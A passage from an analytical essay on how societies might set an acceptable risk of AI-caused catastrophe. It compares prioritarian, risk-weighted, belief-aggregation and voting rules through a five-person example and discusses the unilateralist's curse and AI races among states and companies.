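| Utilitarian sum | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Ex post prioritarian | 22.1% | 22.1% |
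| Fleurbaey | 24.6% | 39.4% |
| Bommier and Zuber | 34.5% | 28.0% |

Both prioritarian rules are neutral between dying together and dying separately because they also assess each person separately and add up the results. Fleurbaey's rule allows much more risk when people would die together, since a shared death leaves no inequality between survivors and victims. The Bommier–Zuber rule allows less risk when people would die together than when they would die separately.

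Like ex post prioritarianism, the Bommier–Zuber rule can override a unanimous choice. Five copies of D would all accept a risk of up to 25%, but with this ε the rule allows at most 17%. The lower limit might be justified if their deaths harmed someone or something else, but the formula includes only the five of them, so it describes an aversion to common risk without justifying it.

### An evolutionary explanation

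Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* that natural selection favours more aversion to common risks than to equivalent independent ones. Suppose every member of a population has either one or three offspring, with equal probability, and then dies. If the outcomes are independent, the average is two and the population doubles each generation. If everyone has the same luck, the population stays the same size in a bad generation and triples in a good one, so over one bad and one good generation it triples instead of quadrupling. If a bad generation meant no offspring at all, the first one would end the population.

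The result is less general than it looks. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes model populations that grow continuously and find that natural selection can be neutral between independent and common risks to birth and death rates. They treat disasters that kill many people at once as a separate case. In *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019), Robson and Samuelson themselves later found that rare common shocks to death rates can even make a population grow faster than constant death rates with the same average would.

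Even if the argument were right about our ancestors, it would explain why people might fear shared risks without showing that they should. Our ancestors' genes did better when some carriers survived, but a government doesn't aim to maximise copies of anyone's genes.

### Is it the same as impatience?

Having children gives people a more direct reason to fear extinction more than their own death. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a selfish person with a family that values its descendants' welfare as much as its own. Suppose that each year a person has a 2% chance of dying and humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct. The selfish person discounts the future by about 3% a year because either event would end their life. A family whose births replace its deaths discounts it by only 1%, because the family would survive the death of any one member but not extinction.

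In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner accept that people may be less willing to risk humanity's extinction from AI than their own deaths. But they say any extra weight on extinction would only add to the discount rate, the yearly rate at which their planner marks down future welfare. They already try several discount rates, so they make no separate correction.

Their own results suggest that this does not work. With growth of 30% a year and γ at 1.5, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% increases the immediate extinction risk that the planner tolerates from 0.08% to 0.28%. At γ = 1, the same change lowers it from 88% to 45%. If extinction is certain to come later, a higher rate always makes the planner less cautious. At γ = 1.5, the planner with the 0.2% rate accepts AI only if humanity survives for at least 3,567 years after AI takes over, while the planner with the 3%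 rate requires only 196 years. A society that dreads extinction more than ordinary death should not be more willing to accept it in two centuries' time.

A higher discount rate reduces the value of the whole future, with or without AI, including the years that extinction would take away. Extra weight on extinction should instead count only against the option that risks it. For example, if society treated a common risk as twice as bad as an independent risk of the same size, the utilitarian limit for the five people would fall from 35.1% to 17.6%.

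*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) found that shared risks to survival lead evolution to favour higher discount rates. But even if a danger makes people impatient, it doesn't follow that their impatience measures how bad the danger is. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) compares a model with ordinary discounting to one with aversion to risk over the whole future. Both can fit the same economy as long as pollution does no harm. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean and colleagues) explains that once pollution can cause a collapse, the choice of model greatly changes how much society should do to prevent it. Data on how people save and invest therefore can't show how much weight extinction should get.

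### The people who would never live

If 800 million people die, the other 7.2 billion can still have children and continue what humanity has started, whereas if everyone dies, all later generations are lost too. This seems the strongest reason to treat the two risks differently, and it does not depend on how the people now alive share their risk.

The loss of future lives could outweigh everything else. Bostrom once estimated that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. A 10% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10^15 lives, more than a million times the 800 million expected deaths in both versions. But this counts people who would never exist as victims, or at least their absence as a loss, and many people reject that. Philosophers who agree that extinction would be terrible often disagree about why, as Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing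 Continued Human Survival*.

Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that the argument also depends on whether the population recovers. If it recovers fully from 800 million deaths, the independent risk reduces the number of future people by almost nothing. But if every later generation is 10% smaller as a result, the independent risk reduces the number of future people by 10%, which is also the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who cares only about the expected number of future people would then have no reason to prefer either risk.

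In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran experiments with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to test whether ordinary people think this way. Participants compared three outcomes adapted from Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The researchers interpreted the latter answer as a judgment that extinction is uniquely bad.

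| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages show how many people judged extinction uniquely bad. Without a prompt, most people seem to have thought mainly about the immediate deaths. More people judged extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterilisation versions, which make those deaths less prominent, although the American increase for sterilisation could be due to chance.

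The low figures don't mean that most people place no value on future generations. If only immediate deaths count, the first difference is four times as large as the second. A person would judge the second difference larger only if they valued humanity's future at more than 4.8 billion lives, or 60% of the present population, so someone who valued it at four billion would still be in the majority.

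The large effect of a short reminder suggests that many people hadn't considered the future until someone mentioned it. A poll about AI risk that mentions only deaths may therefore understate how bad people would think extinction was after more thought.

### Why insurance does not help

Groups can usually bear more risk than their members can alone. The economist Robert Wilson showed in 1968 that if a group's members agree on the odds and can trade risk freely, the group's risk tolerance equals the sum of its members' tolerances. A person's risk tolerance is roughly the largest X for which they would accept a coin flip between winning X and losing half of X.

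Suppose one person has a risk tolerance of $5,000 and another has $10,000. If both have a standard (exponential) utility function, neither would alone accept a coin flip between winning $6,000 and losing $4,000. But if the more cautious person takes a third of the bet and the other takes two thirds, both are better off. Together they behave like one person with a tolerance of $15,000. Insurance markets spread the cost of a hurricane among many investors in the same way, with the most risk-tolerant taking the largest shares.

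People can share losses only if the losses can be divided and someone is left to pay them. With an independent 10% risk of death for each person, there would be survivors to pay. If all eight billion people insured their lives for $100,000, a premium of $10,000 each would cover the claims for the 800 million who died. The insurance would protect families from poverty, although it couldn't transfer the deaths from one person to another. If a single catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect.

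The sum of tolerances therefore does not apply to extinction, and a large population can bear the risk no better than a small one. People can still make payments beforehand, or promise a share of the gains if the project succeeds, but neither changes who dies if it fails. In the five-person example, A would gladly take on E's share of a 10% risk as well as A's own, but the risk cannot be transferred, so E faces the full 10%.

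## When people differ in caution or in beliefs

Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's expected welfare assumes that everyone ranks risky options by expected utility and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Neither assumption is reliable for AI, because a thoughtful person may turn down a gamble that would raise their expected welfare, and estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty.

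### Caution as a separate attitude

In expected utility theory, people are cautious because each extra year or dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that people can also be cautious because they care more about what happens if things go badly. Someone like this might value every year of life equally and still refuse a fair bet on years.

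Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome, which a person is sure to reach or exceed. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. If the outcomes from worst to best are u1, u2, u3 and so on, a gamble is worth

u1 + r(chance of at least u2) × (u2 − u1) + r(chance of at least u3) × (u3 − u2) + …

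With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², an 80% chance counts as 64% and a 30% chance as only 9%. In Buchak's example, a person with a dull job worth 4 could join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of leading to a life worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the job's. Its risk-weighted value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so a person with this r keeps the job.

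The AI project has only one improvement over the worst outcome, from death to v1. With r(p) = p² it is worth (1 − p)² × v1, and so

acceptable risk = 1 − √(v0/v1)

In the five-person example, D then accepts a 13% risk instead of 25%. The value units must now leave out caution, or it would be counted twice. If all five people had this attitude and we added up their risk-weighted prospects, the collective limit would fall from 35.1% to 19.4%.

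D's 13% matches the figure for the earlier D, who valued years by their square root, but the two would behave differently in other choices. The earlier D values cutting the risk of death from 1% to zero as much as cutting it from 51% to 50%, while Buchak's D values the first cut twice as much because it turns a risk into a certainty.

### Why the sum breaks down

Once people weigh risks in this way, society can no longer combine their preferences as Harsanyi did. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) proves that a society of such people will sometimes have to overrule a unanimous choice or pick an option that is sure to turn out worse.

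In a case built on that proof, Ann and Bob both use r(p) = p², and their prospects depend on a coin toss. On tails, Ann gets 30 and Bob gets nothing. On heads, one of them gets 30 for certain and the other gets an 80% chance of 60. Ann prefers the certain 30 because she would then get 30 however the coin lands, which makes her prospects worth 30, against 29.1 with the gamble. Bob's outcome is uncertain either way, and he prefers the gamble because it makes his prospects worth 9.6 instead of 7.5. They therefore agree that Ann should get the certain 30 and Bob the gamble.

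If Ann and Bob are now offered the opposite arrangement with a guaranteed bonus of 0.5 each, both still turn it down. Yet however the coin and the gamble turn out, they would get the same pair of results as under the original arrangement, possibly with Ann's and Bob's results swapped, plus the bonus. Anyone who counts Ann and Bob equally must therefore think the new offer is better in every possible outcome. This conflict would not arise if Ann and Bob maximized expected utility, because both would want the gamble and there would be no unanimous choice to overrule.

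*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) covers a very wide class of theories of choice. The class includes close relatives of Buchak's theory, but it assumes that people follow expected utility when they know the odds. The paper shows that a society can respect unanimity and never prefer an option that is worse in every outcome only if everyone maximises expected utility and holds the same beliefs. Society must then use a weighted sum.

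Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin (2004), in *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, prove three impossibility results for people whose probabilities differ. When everyone shares the same probabilities, they find conditions that allow alternatives to expected utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove theorems like Harsanyi's without assuming expected utility. But they use a single ranking of prospects for everybody, so their theorems help little when people differ in caution.

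This conflict can arise when people must compare projects that would distribute the gains differently, as well as decide whether to risk extinction at all. It need not arise when the only choice is between life as it is and a gamble on extinction, because neither option is better in every outcome.

### Whose caution should count?

Suppose an acquaintance hurts a shoulder, and you can't tell whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose heat for yourself, but should give the acquaintance ice unless you know they would take the risk. In general, Buchak thinks that when you choose for someone else, you should use their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still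 reasonable. This is because we owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off than to someone who merely misses out on something better.

From this rule, Buchak argues for a way of ranking whole societies. The argument puts people in the place of Harsanyi's observer, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they will be in society. It has five premises:

- They agree on how good each position would be for the person in it.
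- They give themselves an equal chance of being each person.
- They maximise risk-weighted expected utility.
- They use the most cautious reasonable attitude.
- What they would choose determines how we should distribute benefits.

The worse off therefore count for more, and each person's weight depends on their rank. With p² and five people, the worst off gets 9/25 of the weight, and the others get 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, in order. This weighting differs from the prioritarianism discussed earlier, in which a person's weight depends on how badly off they are, whatever their rank.

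Buchak's paper considers only societies whose outcomes are certain. If we extend the rule to the five-person example, priority by rank and caution pull in opposite directions:

| | No extra caution | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 35.1% | 19.4% |
| The worse off count more, by rank | 45.8% | 26.4% |

Rank weights raise the limit because they favour A, who is worst off and wants the project most, while caution lowers it. Buchak's argument uses the same function for both, which gives a limit of 26.4%. A more cautious function, p³, would give 22.7%. The argument doesn't determine how much caution is reasonable, except that caring only about the worst case is too much.

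The philosopher John Rawls, who made the veil of ignorance famous, rejected the equal-chance premise. He denied that people behind the veil could assign any probabilities, and concluded that they would look only at the worst position. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, also calls Buchak's version of the premise untenable.

The premise about caution matters more for AI. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, sets out three views of how to choose for someone else: we may use any reasonable attitude to risk, we must use one particular attitude, or we must defer to theirs. Buchak combines the last two, and Thoma finds the combination hard to defend. If concern for the person's worst possible future justifies caution, it is unclear why that concern should stop mattering once we learn that the person is bold. Buchak answers that the person's own willingness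 to take the risk is a new justification, which we can give them if things go badly.

Intuitions conflict about how cautious to be when choosing for other people. Thoma describes the philosopher Luc Bovens's view that we may choose more cautiously for people than they would for themselves. A review of experiments found that people are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. Thoma also cites a disagreement about vulnerable people. Some think their vulnerability is a strong reason for caution, while others think a gamble can be right for them if it offers their only chance of a minimally decent life. Some of the world's poorest people might say this about AI.

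Thoma herself suggests asking whether people value security for its own sake or are cautious only as a way of pursuing other goals. Imagine that a patient must choose between losing two years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. The average loss is smaller with the second option (1.8 years), but a cautious patient may prefer the first. Suppose a doctor picks the second and the patient loses no years. If the patient valued security for its own sake, they have still lost something they cared about, and the doctor should have deferred to them. If they were cautious only as a way of pursuing a long life, they got what they wanted, and the case for deferring is much weaker.

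Nebel objects to the step from the veil to a decision under risk. Suppose Cat and Dan face two equally likely states of the world, and both use r(p) = p². Under the first policy, Cat gets 24 in the first state and 56 in the second, while Dan gets 32 in both. Under the second policy, Cat gets 52 in the first state and 24 in the second, while Dan gets 24 in the first and 52 in the second. Both prefer the first policy, which is worth 32 to each of them, to the second, which is worth 31. Someone behind the veil doesn't know which state they will be in or which person they will be, so they face four equally likely outcomes under each policy. They value the first policy's outcomes (24, 32, 32, 56) at 30 and the second's (24, 24, 52, 52) at 31, so they choose the second policy, although Cat and Dan both prefer the first.

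That is awkward for an argument meant to justify policies to each person. Nebel examines two alternatives, one applying the rank weights to people's prospects and the other applying them to each outcome separately, and finds that each fails in some other case. In the five-person example, all three methods give 26.4% because a catastrophe leaves everyone at zero. The objection therefore matters less for extinction than for how AI's other effects are distributed among people.

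Buchak (2026) still defends a tight connection between taking risks for others and distributing benefits, but treats it as a schema that can take several specific forms.

### One risk, many attitudes, no safe option

Buchak's rule is easiest to apply to a single person, because we can follow that person's attitude to risk once we know it. An AI project exposes everyone to the same risk, so a government can't follow both a bold citizen and a cautious one. Thoma mentions a proposal to use the average attitude in the population. Buchak, however, writes that the willingness of most people to take a risk should not sway us if a sizeable minority would refuse it.

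So a reasonable minority could set the limit for everyone, and much depends on who counts as reasonable. For caution alone to explain why half of the Australian respondents refused a 1% risk, r would have to be about p⁴⁰ (for someone with 40 years left who would gain 20). Such a person would treat a 90% chance of something good as if it were a 1.5% chance. Buchak gives the example of someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident, and calls that attitude coherent but unreasonable. The respondents' refusal would also be coherent but unreasonable, unless they had other reasons for it, such as concern for humanity's survival.

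A deeper problem with telling a society to be cautious is that delaying AI is also a risk, especially for people who are old or ill, whereas ice was plainly the safer treatment for the shoulder. Suppose A's remaining life without AI is worth 8. If that 8 is certain, p² lowers A's limit from 80% to 55%. But if it is the average of a 20% chance that ordinary medicine will give A a life worth 40 and an 80% chance of dying almost at once, A's two options are gambles on the same prize. A should then choose the one with the better odds, so the limit is 80% again, however cautious A is.

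Caution does favour delay for D, who has a fairly secure life ahead. "Choose the most cautious option" therefore has no clear meaning for A and D together until someone decides what to compare the project with. A defender of delay could reply that a catastrophe, unlike A's early death, would also end humanity. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how bad extinction is, which people can accept without being cautious.

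### Averaging beliefs

When people disagree about the risk, a society that averages their estimates and then adds up everyone's welfare at that average can reject a project that all of them want, even if they all maximise expected utility. Suppose A thinks the risk of catastrophe is 75% and D thinks it is 20%. The most they would accept is 80% and 25% respectively, so both want to go ahead. A expects welfare of 10 with the project instead of 8 without it, and D expects 64 instead of 60. At their average estimate of 47.5%, the project would be worth 21 to A and 42 to D. That adds up to 63, less than the 68 they have now, so a society made up of these two would reject the project.

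Different weights would solve this case but create others like it. According to Zuber, the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) showed that no such method respects unanimity in every case when people differ in both tastes and beliefs. Zuber adds that a weaker unanimity condition, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers an option, still allows a dictator, one person whose preferences always decide.

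*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) divides the solutions into those that relax the demands on society's rationality and those that relax the requirement to respect unanimity. One solution of the first kind adds up each person's expected value, calculated from that person's own estimate. A's 10 and D's 64 make 74, so the project goes ahead. But society then has no estimate of its own, since it uses 75% for A's death and 20% for D's, although they would die in the same catastrophe.

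### Two states that agree to race

The case for relaxing the respect for unanimity is that people can agree for reasons that contradict each other. Suppose two rival states could race to build advanced AI, with a 20% risk that the race ends in a catastrophe. If it doesn't, life in the winning state is worth 2 and life in the losing state 0.4, compared with 1 in each today. Each state believes that it has a 90% chance of winning, so each expects

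0.8 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 1.47

Both states therefore prefer racing to the status quo. But their chances of winning can't both be 90%. If they share the same beliefs, one state's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, and their expected values add up to 0.8 × (2 + 0.4), or 1.92. That is less than today's total of 2, so at least one of them should refuse. A state gains from the race only if its chance of winning is more than 53%, which can't be true of both.

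Overconfidence also raises the risk of catastrophe that the two states will accept. At even odds of winning, each would accept a risk of up to 16.7%. If each is 90% sure of winning, the limit is 45.7%, even though neither is more careless about extinction than before.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a voting example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all welcome a two-thirds majority rule, because each camp believes it has more than two thirds of the voters.

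Mongin argues that an outside observer needs a reason to prefer the race, and that simply preferring it is not a reason. The observer could borrow the states' own reasons, but one state's reason is that it will win and the other's is that the first will lose, so nobody can accept both. Each state may still have reasoned well from its own evidence.

Someone might object that an observer has no business overruling two parties who agree. Mongin separates the two questions. A decision can be legitimate because the people concerned made it, without being good for them. (Real states may also race only because they expect their rivals to race anyway, and then they have not agreed to anything.)

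### Repairs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone holds the same beliefs about the events that matter to the choice. This is enough to restore a version of Harsanyi's result, in which society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. In the race, averaging the states' beliefs gives each state a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 0.96 and society refuses.

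The result again leaves the weights open, including whether a safety researcher's estimate should count for more than a pensioner's. The weights matter a great deal. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a minority of very high answers pulled the equal-weight average up to more than three times the median.

Even agreement on the probabilities can mislead. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses bets on horses to discuss a problem that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance. In an AI version, one laboratory's tests of a new system might leave ten equally likely explanations of its behaviour, nine harmless and one fatal. Another laboratory's tests might leave nine different harmless explanations and the same fatal one. Both laboratories put the risk at 10%, so D would go ahead. If they had shared their results, they would have seen that only the fatal explanation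 fits both sets of tests.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation*, object that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition would also know enough to pool their information. Multiplying people's probabilities together instead of averaging them (geometric averaging) avoids the mistake, since any explanation that one laboratory has ruled out gets a probability of zero. But one person who is certain that AI is safe could then reduce society's estimate of the risk to zero.

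Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test, the no-betting condition, under which a unanimous preference counts only if some single belief would justify it for everyone. They think trade based on different tastes is fine, because tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. The race fails this test because no such belief exists. A and D's shared preference passes, because both would go ahead if they both thought the risk was 20%.

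A stricter standard, due to Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues (2014), endorses an option only if it is better under every plausible belief, including every mixture of the beliefs people hold. If we judge by total welfare, the rules give these answers:

| Rule | The race | A at 75% and D at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every unanimous preference | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Average the beliefs, add the welfare | Refuse | Refuse |
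| No-betting condition | Does not support going ahead | Supports going ahead |
| Better under every plausible belief | Refuse | No answer |

The race is the easy case, because the two states disagree only about who will win, and the total is 1.92 either way. A and D disagree about how likely everyone is to die, which changes the total. The no-betting condition approves their project because of a belief that A rejects. If A is right about the risk, D is making a terrible mistake, even if some other belief would have justified the project. The strict standard is too demanding, because estimates of the risk differ so much that it would hardly ever yield an answer about AI.

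Many people have no exact estimate of the risk. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) suggests respecting only those preferences that hold across all the beliefs a person considers possible. If D thinks the risk is between 5% and 40%, D has no such preference for or against the project. Looser versions of the idea run into spurious unanimity again. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that this can happen even among people with the same range of beliefs. For example, both states might put their own chance of winning anywhere between 10% and 90%, and both might choose to race because they focus on the high end.

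### A planner who distrusts every model

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with the question of how a policymaker should regulate AI when some experts expect it to bring medical advances and others fear extinction (the paper cites Jones for the latter). Mudekereza imagines a planner who worries that everybody's beliefs may be wrong and wants a policy that does reasonably well even if they are. Surprisingly, such a planner adopts one person's belief rather than averaging everyone's. A revised version from February 2026, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, keeps this conclusion.

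One reason is that a cautious planner who combined several beliefs would have to change the mixture for each policy, and the resulting beliefs would be very sensitive to what each policy does. Another is that the planner trusts a mixture less than the models it came from, which has some appeal in the case of AI. If the experts in Field's survey who see AI as a tool put the risk at 1%, and those who see it as an agent put it at 49%, the average is 25%, but neither view of how AI works supports that number.

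But it is hard to accept that a government should adopt one person's belief. The planner does so because it maximizes welfare by the planner's own measure, which is no evidence that the belief is true. Citizens who hold the other belief would find that it had no influence on a decision that might kill them.

Mudekereza shows that averaging becomes possible again if people's tastes differ and some of them have at least one belief in common. If the beliefs also have enough structure, society's estimate is a weighted average of people's central estimates, with more weight on those who consider a narrower range of possibilities. This weighting makes sense if people are confident because they know more. But the two states in the race were also confident, and a planner could not have used their confidence to predict who would win.

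## Votes, vetoes and decisions by a few

The rules so far need a planner who knows how good each person's life is, but a vote needs only a yes or no from each person. It still produces a highest acceptable risk, which is the highest risk that enough people would accept to reach the required number of yes votes.

| Rule for the five people | Yes votes needed | Highest risk allowed | Whose limit it is |
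|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can launch alone | 1 | 80% | A |
| Two people are enough | 2 | 50% | B |
| Majority | 3 | 30% | C |
| Four out of five | 4 | 25% | D |
| Everyone has a veto | 5 | 3.8% | E |

Under majority rule, a 28% risk passes by three votes to two and a 32% risk fails by the same margin. Even if everyone's views stay the same, changing the rule can move the highest accepted risk from 3.8% to 80%.

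The first and last rules get more extreme as a group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very bold and someone very cautious. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would refuse even a 1% risk. If we picked ten of them at random and gave each a veto, a 1% risk would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing.

Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, find that a group can be more cautious or more willing to take risks than any of its members. In their example, two managers consider a bet that either wins or loses 10. One would want at least a 25% chance of winning and the other at least 58%. If both have to approve, the pair behaves as if it needed 73%, and if either can approve alone, 11%. This happens because the managers in the model sometimes make mistakes. When both have to approve, a bad project gets through only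 if both err, and when either can approve alone, the pair misses a good project only if both err. If they voted without mistakes, the figures would be 58% and 25%.

### When the middle voter decides

The majority limit is the median of the five individual limits. This is an example of the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. The theorem applies when the options lie along a single line and voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. If everyone votes for what they prefer, the median voter's favourite beats any other option in a majority vote.

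The median also gives people no reason to lie. Suppose a government asks all five people for their limits before it knows the risk, and the risk turns out to be 37.5%. If the government uses the average of the limits, 37.8%, the project goes ahead, but E could have stopped it by claiming a limit of zero. That lie would not change the result under the median rule.

But the median can be unstable when opinion is divided. If a society were split almost evenly between people in Jones's model with logarithmic utility and those with γ = 2, a few voters would decide whether it accepted a total risk of 33% or 4%.

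The theorem does not hold if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose A, C and D vote on whether to develop AI fast, develop it slowly or ban it. A wants fast development most but prefers a ban to slow development, because slow development would come too late for A and still endanger A's grandchild. D ranks the options slow, fast, ban, and C ranks them ban, slow, fast. Slow beats fast, a ban beats slow and fast beats a ban, each by two votes to one, so whoever decides the order of the votes can choose the result.

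The same problem arises when people vote on how to share the gains as well as how much risk to take, because majority rule usually has no stable winner when a vote covers more than one issue at once. Any three of the five could outvote the other two and take their share, and the two could then tempt one of the three into a new majority.

### What a vote leaves out

At a risk of 28%, C gains one unit of value from going ahead and E loses 12.6, but each has one vote, and C's vote passes the project. At 32%, the project would raise total welfare by 8.8 units, but it fails because C would lose one unit and so votes against it. If medicine made A's life after success worth 400 units instead of 40, the highest risk a utilitarian would accept would rise from 35.1% to 71.5%, while the highest risk a majority would accept would stay at 30%.

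Ignoring how much people stand to gain or lose also has an advantage, because no official has to judge whether someone's enormous expected gain is real. A vote also comes close to the utilitarian answer when people have similar amounts at stake, but A's and E's stakes are not similar.

The result also depends on who can vote. If D and E were too young, the median of the remaining three would be 50%. If D could vote but E lived abroad and could not, a vote on a 32% risk would end in a tie instead of a defeat. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a fair American referendum would leave out nearly everyone who shares the risk. Future people can't vote, and those who claim to speak for them disagree about whether they would want more caution or more speed.

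### The unilateralist's curse

When anyone can launch alone, A goes ahead at 80% because A really would accept that risk. But the same rule can also expose a group to a risk that none of its members would accept. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of a project, with some random error, and launches it if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one of them launches is

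1 − (1 − p)^N

With five actors and p at 20%, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With 20 actors it is 99%. The most optimistic actor decides, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. (The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.)

Suppose five companies would each accept a risk of up to 25%. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the true risk is 36%, each company has about a 14% chance of estimating it below 25%, and there is about a 50% chance that at least one launches. A group of companies that all have D's limit can therefore act as if its limit were much higher.

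Unlike a difference in tolerance, this case involves a mistake. If the companies pooled their evidence, they would see that the risk was too high and none would launch. Showing A the same evidence would change nothing, because A knowingly accepts a 36% risk. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company that goes ahead when others hold back may have either a lower estimate of the risk or a higher limit.

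Actors who can't share their evidence can still protect themselves by requiring stronger evidence before they launch a project. In a version of the model where the project is as likely to be good as bad, a single actor should launch whenever its estimate of the project's value is above zero. With two actors, each should wait until its estimate is 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, one standard deviation.

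Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote. In the example with five actors, each with a 20% chance of error, a majority would wrongly approve the launch only 5.8% of the time if their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will tend to make the same mistake, and a vote will do little to prevent it.

Vetoes cause the opposite problem. If each of five actors has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution like this. When the risk is extinction, wrongly approving a project is worse than wrongly vetoing one, because people can reverse a veto later, although A may have died by then.

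Voluntary restraint has worked at least once. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and they kept to the agreement until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

The main objection is that history seems to favour people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites their admission that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent thinkers for other reasons. The objection is also weaker for extinction,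 because nobody can look back on a decision that killed everyone, so a good historical record is weak evidence about decisions that could.

### Are the people who decide unusually bold?

No country has held a vote on how much risk from AI to accept. Growiec and Prettner expect a few people, such as political leaders and the heads of the leading AI companies, to decide for everybody. They call this a "dictatorial mode of preference aggregation" and argue that these people's public appearances and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Humanity might then act much more boldly than its average or median member would.

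They represent such bold decision-makers by giving their planner a lower γ. In the earlier results for a 3% discount rate, lowering γ raised the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 45%. At γ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain death. So it would matter a great deal if the people in charge were bold, but their public appearances are weak evidence that they are.

According to Growiec and Prettner, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned risk figures of about 10–25%, and all continue to build. Their estimates would show what risk they are willing to accept only if each could stop the whole project by stopping their own company's work. But each may believe that others would build the same technology anyway. If the head of a company thinks the risk is 20% without their company and 18% with it, taking part makes sense even for someone as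 cautious as E.

Competition can lead people to move fast even when they fear catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a rational leader might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the actors who fear catastrophe most can have the strongest reason to race if they think their rivals are less careful. The paper calls this a form of the unilateralist's curse, but unlike the usual curse, it depends on distrust of a rival and doesn't require random error. Competition doesn't always create this pressure, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds that when they are nearly level, pausing can be the best choice for each, even if both are purely self-interested.

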